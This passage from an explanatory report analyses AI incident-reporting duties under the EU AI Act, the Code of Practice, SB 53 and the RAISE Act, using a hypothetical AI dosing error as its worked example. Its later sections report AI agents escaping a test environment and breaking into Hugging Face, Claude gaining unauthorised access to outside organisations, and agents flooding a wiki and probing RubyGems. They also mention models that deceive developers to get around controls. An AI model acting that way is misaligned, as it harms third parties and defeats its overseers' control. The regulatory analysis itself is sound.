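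This arrangement works only if the developer can recover the money from the hospital. Hospitals with strong bargaining power may insist on a contract that rules out such claims, and developers with more leverage may insist on one that makes the hospital cover everything. The developer also has to prove what the hospital did wrong, which gives it a financial reason to record whether doctors check the model's doses. Those records would also let it notice when doctors have stopped checking, before anyone is hurt.

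## When must an incident be reported if the AI was only one of its causes?

A developer may have to report an incident even if its AI system was only one of several causes, and long before a court divides the loss. The main reporting rules cover harm that a system helped to cause, including through someone else's decision, even if the system would not have been enough to cause it alone. Whether a report is due therefore tends to depend more on how serious the harm was and what kind of system was involved than on causation.

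### Why a weaker causal finding is enough

A court that wrongly finds that a model caused an injury makes the developer pay for somebody else's mistake, whereas a report to a regulator about a model that played no part mainly wastes some time. The report also has to be made before most of the evidence is available. An investigator may need months to collect the logs, blood tests and old prescriptions that show whether the output was necessary, and meanwhile other hospitals may be relying on the same model. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* puts early warning first among the aims of the EU's reporting duty.

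Suppose a report costs the developer and the regulator 10,000 in staff time. If the output was a cause, the report has a 1 in 10 chance of preventing another overdose that would cost 1,000,000, so it is worth 100,000 on average. Reporting then makes sense whenever the probability that the output was a cause exceeds 10%. In a lawsuit, the two possible mistakes cost about the same, because either the patient or the developer wrongly bears the 1,000,000. This difference is a reason for courts to require that causation be more likely than not, and for regulators to require reports at a lower probability.

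### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment and credit scoring, and some that are part of regulated products. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes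 aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days and a suspected link is enough. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for "widespread infringements", which are breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests in several member states.

The first report does not have to be complete. The provider must then investigate, but it has to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft mentions software updates and changes to log files as possible examples. A developer that corrects its model the day after an overdose without telling them could therefore break this rule, and would make the incident harder to replay.

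The time limit runs from when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, but an event counts as one only if an AI system led to the harm. The more sensible reading is that time starts when the provider knows about the harm and has reason to think its system was involved, rather than when its investigation has established the link. Under the second reading, a provider could argue that it was not yet "aware" and delay the report by investigating slowly.

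### When Article 73 takes effect

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for reporting serious incidents. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, then postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also gives 2 December 2027 for the related duty of some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights.

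Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main requirements for high-risk systems, so a lawyer could argue that it has formally applied since August 2026. Even so, it would cover almost nothing until the rules on which systems are high-risk apply, and the amendment appears to have postponed those too.

The Commission's consultation on its draft guidance closed on 7 November 2025. A final version may have been published since, so providers should check for one before relying on the wording discussed here.

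### "In its concrete form"

Paragraph 13 of the draft treats an incident or malfunction as causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. This but-for test requires only necessity, so the wrong output in the dosing case passes even though the omitted check and the disabled alarm were also necessary. In one of the draft's examples, which has the same structure, an AI system analyses a medical image wrongly, a physician relies on the analysis and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed.

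German criminal courts have long used almost the same phrase in their version of the but-for test. The phrase helps when an output made a harm worse, for example by turning kidney damage into kidney failure. The harm in its concrete form was then kidney failure, so the output caused it. But read too literally, the phrase would also cover a faulty scheduling tool that only delayed the overdose by ten minutes.

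The draft adds that it is enough if the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred". This seems to combine two different standards. If the evidence suggests a 33% probability that the output was necessary for the harm, a provider could call that reasonably likely, but not more probable than not. Article 73 itself requires only a reasonable likelihood, and the lower standard also better serves the aim of early warning.

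The test becomes less reliable when the doctor also reads the misprinted table, which gives the same tenfold dose. The draft describes a malfunction as a system not performing as intended, so "without it" should mean that the model gave the correct dose, not that it gave no answer. The doctor would then have seen two different doses. If that would have made her check which was right, the output was necessary for the harm and paragraph 13 is satisfied. If she would have followed the table anyway, the patient would have suffered the same harm, and the developer has nothing to report under paragraph 13.

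That is a bad result for an early warning system, because the model's error would be just as dangerous at a hospital without the misprinted table. It also makes the duty depend on something the developer is unlikely to discover within 15 days. Article 73 refers to a causal link but doesn't define it as necessity, so its wording doesn't require this result. The NESS test would find such a link. German courts make an exception for such cases, treating each of several conditions as a cause if removing any one of them would not have changed the outcome but removing all of them would have. The Commission could solve the problem by adding a similar sentence to its guidance.

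### "Unexpected errors by the system-users"

Paragraph 14 of the draft also limits the duty to incidents in which the user used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents "due to" unexpected use or "unexpected errors by the system-users". In the dosing case, the overdose was due to the doctor omitting the check as well as to the model's output.

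If paragraph 14 excludes every incident in which a user's error was necessary for the harm, the developer doesn't have to report the overdose. But that reading would often exclude the draft's own example of the misled physician too, since a more careful physician might have noticed that the image analysis was wrong. If paragraph 14 excludes only incidents in which the error explains the whole harm without the AI, it adds very little, because those incidents already fail the test in paragraph 13.

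Concentrating on the word "unexpected" makes more sense. If doctors skip the check one time in five, the developer should expect them to. The AI Act also treats such errors as foreseeable, since Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. On this reading, the omitted check doesn't cancel the duty to report, though a doctor entering false patient data to obtain a higher dose might.

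Without the misprinted table, paragraph 13 clearly favours a report, and the developer can argue against one only by relying on the user-error exclusion in paragraph 14. With the misprinted table, the but-for test may remove the duty to report. The misprint does not affect the user-error exclusion, because it was not an error by a user of the AI system. The pharmacists who switched off the alarm may not be users either. In that case, paragraph 14 could excuse the developer because of the omitted check but not because of the disabled alarm, although both were necessary for the overdose.

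A developer also has an interest in judging a user's error to be unexpected, so it would be safer to require the developer to describe the error in the report than to let the error excuse it from reporting.

### Which rule covers the dosing case

When Article 73 takes effect, it will require reports about medical devices only for breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. It therefore won't require a report of the overdose if the hospital's dosing tool is a medical device, as software sold to recommend doses for individual patients usually is. It probably won't require one for the misread image in the Commission's example either.

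Harm to patients instead falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which is already in force and has a lower causal threshold. The manufacturer must report a serious incident once a causal relationship with its device is "reasonably possible". The Regulation also covers incidents that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health, so a manufacturer could have to report a tenfold dose that the pharmacy's alarm stopped. Its definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features". This deals with user error better than paragraph 14 does, because it covers mistakes that a product's design encourages.

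A doctor might also have asked a general-purpose chatbot. If the developer did not intend it for medical use, the chatbot is probably neither a medical device nor a high-risk system, but its developer may have a separate duty to report.

### General-purpose models

That duty, in Article 55 of the AI Act, applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These providers must report relevant information about serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An overdose caused by a chatbot could therefore be reportable under Article 55 now, although Article 73 has no practical effect yet.

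Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models does. Companies that sign it agree to report harm when they establish or reasonably suspect that their model led to it, directly or indirectly. They have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, which avoids the awkward feature of Article 73.

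### Rules and definitions elsewhere

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster above the law's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage. The law does not define "materially contribute". The phrase clearly covers contributions that were not sufficient to cause the disaster, and it might cover some that weren't even necessary, as the English doctrine of material contribution does. But "materially" might exclude a contribution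 that was necessary but tiny.

SB 53 also covers a loss of control over a model that causes a single death or injury. A critical safety incident can also occur without harm, if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The dosing case fits none of these descriptions. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows SB 53 but allows only 72 hours for reporting. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

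Definitions for collecting statistics can be broader, because nobody is penalized for failing to comply with them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition the Commission's draft quotes, counts an event as an incident if the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This includes harm from a system that worked exactly as its developer intended. The OECD uses the term "hazard" for an event that could have caused harm but didn't.

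The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is "implicated". It could record both wrong figures in the dosing case without anyone deciding what the doctor would have done. This standard suits an archive whose editors work mainly from news reports, but it means an entry is not evidence that the AI was a cause.

| Rule or definition | Causal wording | What triggers a report | Time limit |
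|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | "Directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm | A causal link or its reasonable likelihood; for a death, suspicion | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The same | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice | The model directly or indirectly led to the harm | An established or reasonably suspected link | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
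| SB 53 | "Materially contribute", for catastrophic risks | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| RAISE Act | Largely follows SB 53 | Learning of a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| OECD | "Directly or indirectly leads to" harm | No duty to report | None |
| AI Incident Database | AI system "implicated" | Voluntary submission | None |

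### OpenAI's report to the AI Office

The first serious test of the EU's rules involved AI agents acting without a human user. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office.

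In September OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the Code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident doesn't fit either category cleanly. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

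There are conflicting accounts of what OpenAI reported to the EU. According to *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 7 September, while discussing the wiki, that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) took this to be a report about the wiki and doubted that the law required it, since nobody had died, critical infrastructure had kept running, and a wiki full of agents' messages fell far short of serious harm to property.

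But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki incident. Euractiv is probably right, because its account distinguishes the two incidents and agrees with that of Bastians and Herbosch. If so, Hennis explains well why OpenAI might have decided not to report the wiki incident.

A Commission spokesperson also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a third incident. Independent security researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. The Code requires a report on reasonable suspicion, so being unable to confirm a link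 doesn't by itself remove the duty to report. The stronger argument against a duty is that no serious harm seems to have followed.

The doubt about the Hugging Face incident is instead about the scope of the law. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". A model that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world, but the phrase seems to describe tests that a developer plans to run there, and OpenAI did not plan this one. So the main disputes have been about the seriousness of the harm and the scope of the law, and OpenAI has not needed to argue that its agents were only one of the causes.

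### The Commission's questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and used it that month to demand information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

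In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission presumably asked for the number of incidents because it doubts that the reports it has received are complete.

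Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Too many reports or too few

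The Commission's draft warns that without a focus on serious incidents, authorities would receive information that requires no action. The rates used earlier for the dosing case suggest how large this problem could be. Suppose that 500 hospitals each ask the model 20,000 questions a year, and that 1 in every 1,000 answers gives ten times the correct dose. If every wrong dose had to be reported, authorities would receive 10,000 reports a year about this one model. But checks and alarms stop most of these errors, so only 1 answer in 100,000 leads to an overdose, and a rule limited to overdoses would produce 100 reports. The harm threshold removes 99% of the reports without requiring a strict test of causation.

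Deciding what counts as serious is also difficult. Before the Act was final, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* noted that this threshold would be hard to apply uniformly. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the threshold fairly narrowly, given that the one incident it is known to have reported was also the most serious.

Under-reporting is harder to correct than over-reporting. A regulator can set aside a report it didn't need, but it may never hear about an incident that a company chose not to report. The RubyGems incident came to light only because outside researchers investigated it. To make companies less reluctant to report, the Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis notes. That statement does not stop a claimant's lawyer from using the facts in a report, whereas American law keeps the NTSB's accident reports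 out of civil suits for damages.

A broad causal test with a high harm threshold is probably the best combination for urgent reports. But authorities would then hear nothing about the other 9,900 wrong doses, which would have revealed the defect much sooner. Developers could report those as a regular count instead of individually. Hennis points out that companies are already expected under the Code to consider near misses when they assess risks, although the AI Act doesn't mention them.

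### What the first report should record

The Code asks companies to describe the chain of events that led to the harm and their model's part in it. An early report can do this before anyone is ready to write a full finding, provided that it separates two kinds of confidence. Investigators may be sure that something happened without knowing whether the harm depended on it. Ten days after the overdose, the developer and the hospital might be able to write:

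| Condition | Did it happen? | Would the patient have escaped harm without it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a tenfold dose | Almost certainly; the log shows it | Probably; the doctor entered the figure unchanged, but nobody has yet examined her earlier prescriptions |
| The doctor omitted the check | Probably; she did not open the electronic handbook | Almost certainly; the handbook gives the correct dose |
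| The pharmacy's alarm was off | Almost certainly; the settings show it | Very probably; nobody has yet tested the alarm with this order |
| A misprinted table misled the doctor | Unknown; nobody has asked her about it | Unknown |

The table on the wall belongs in the report even though its role is unknown, because other hospitals may have copies. If the doctor later says that she read it and would have followed it whatever the model answered, the developer should change the entry for the output to record that the model gave one of two wrong figures, either of which would have led to the overdose. The developer should not withdraw the report, since the model still gives the wrong dose.
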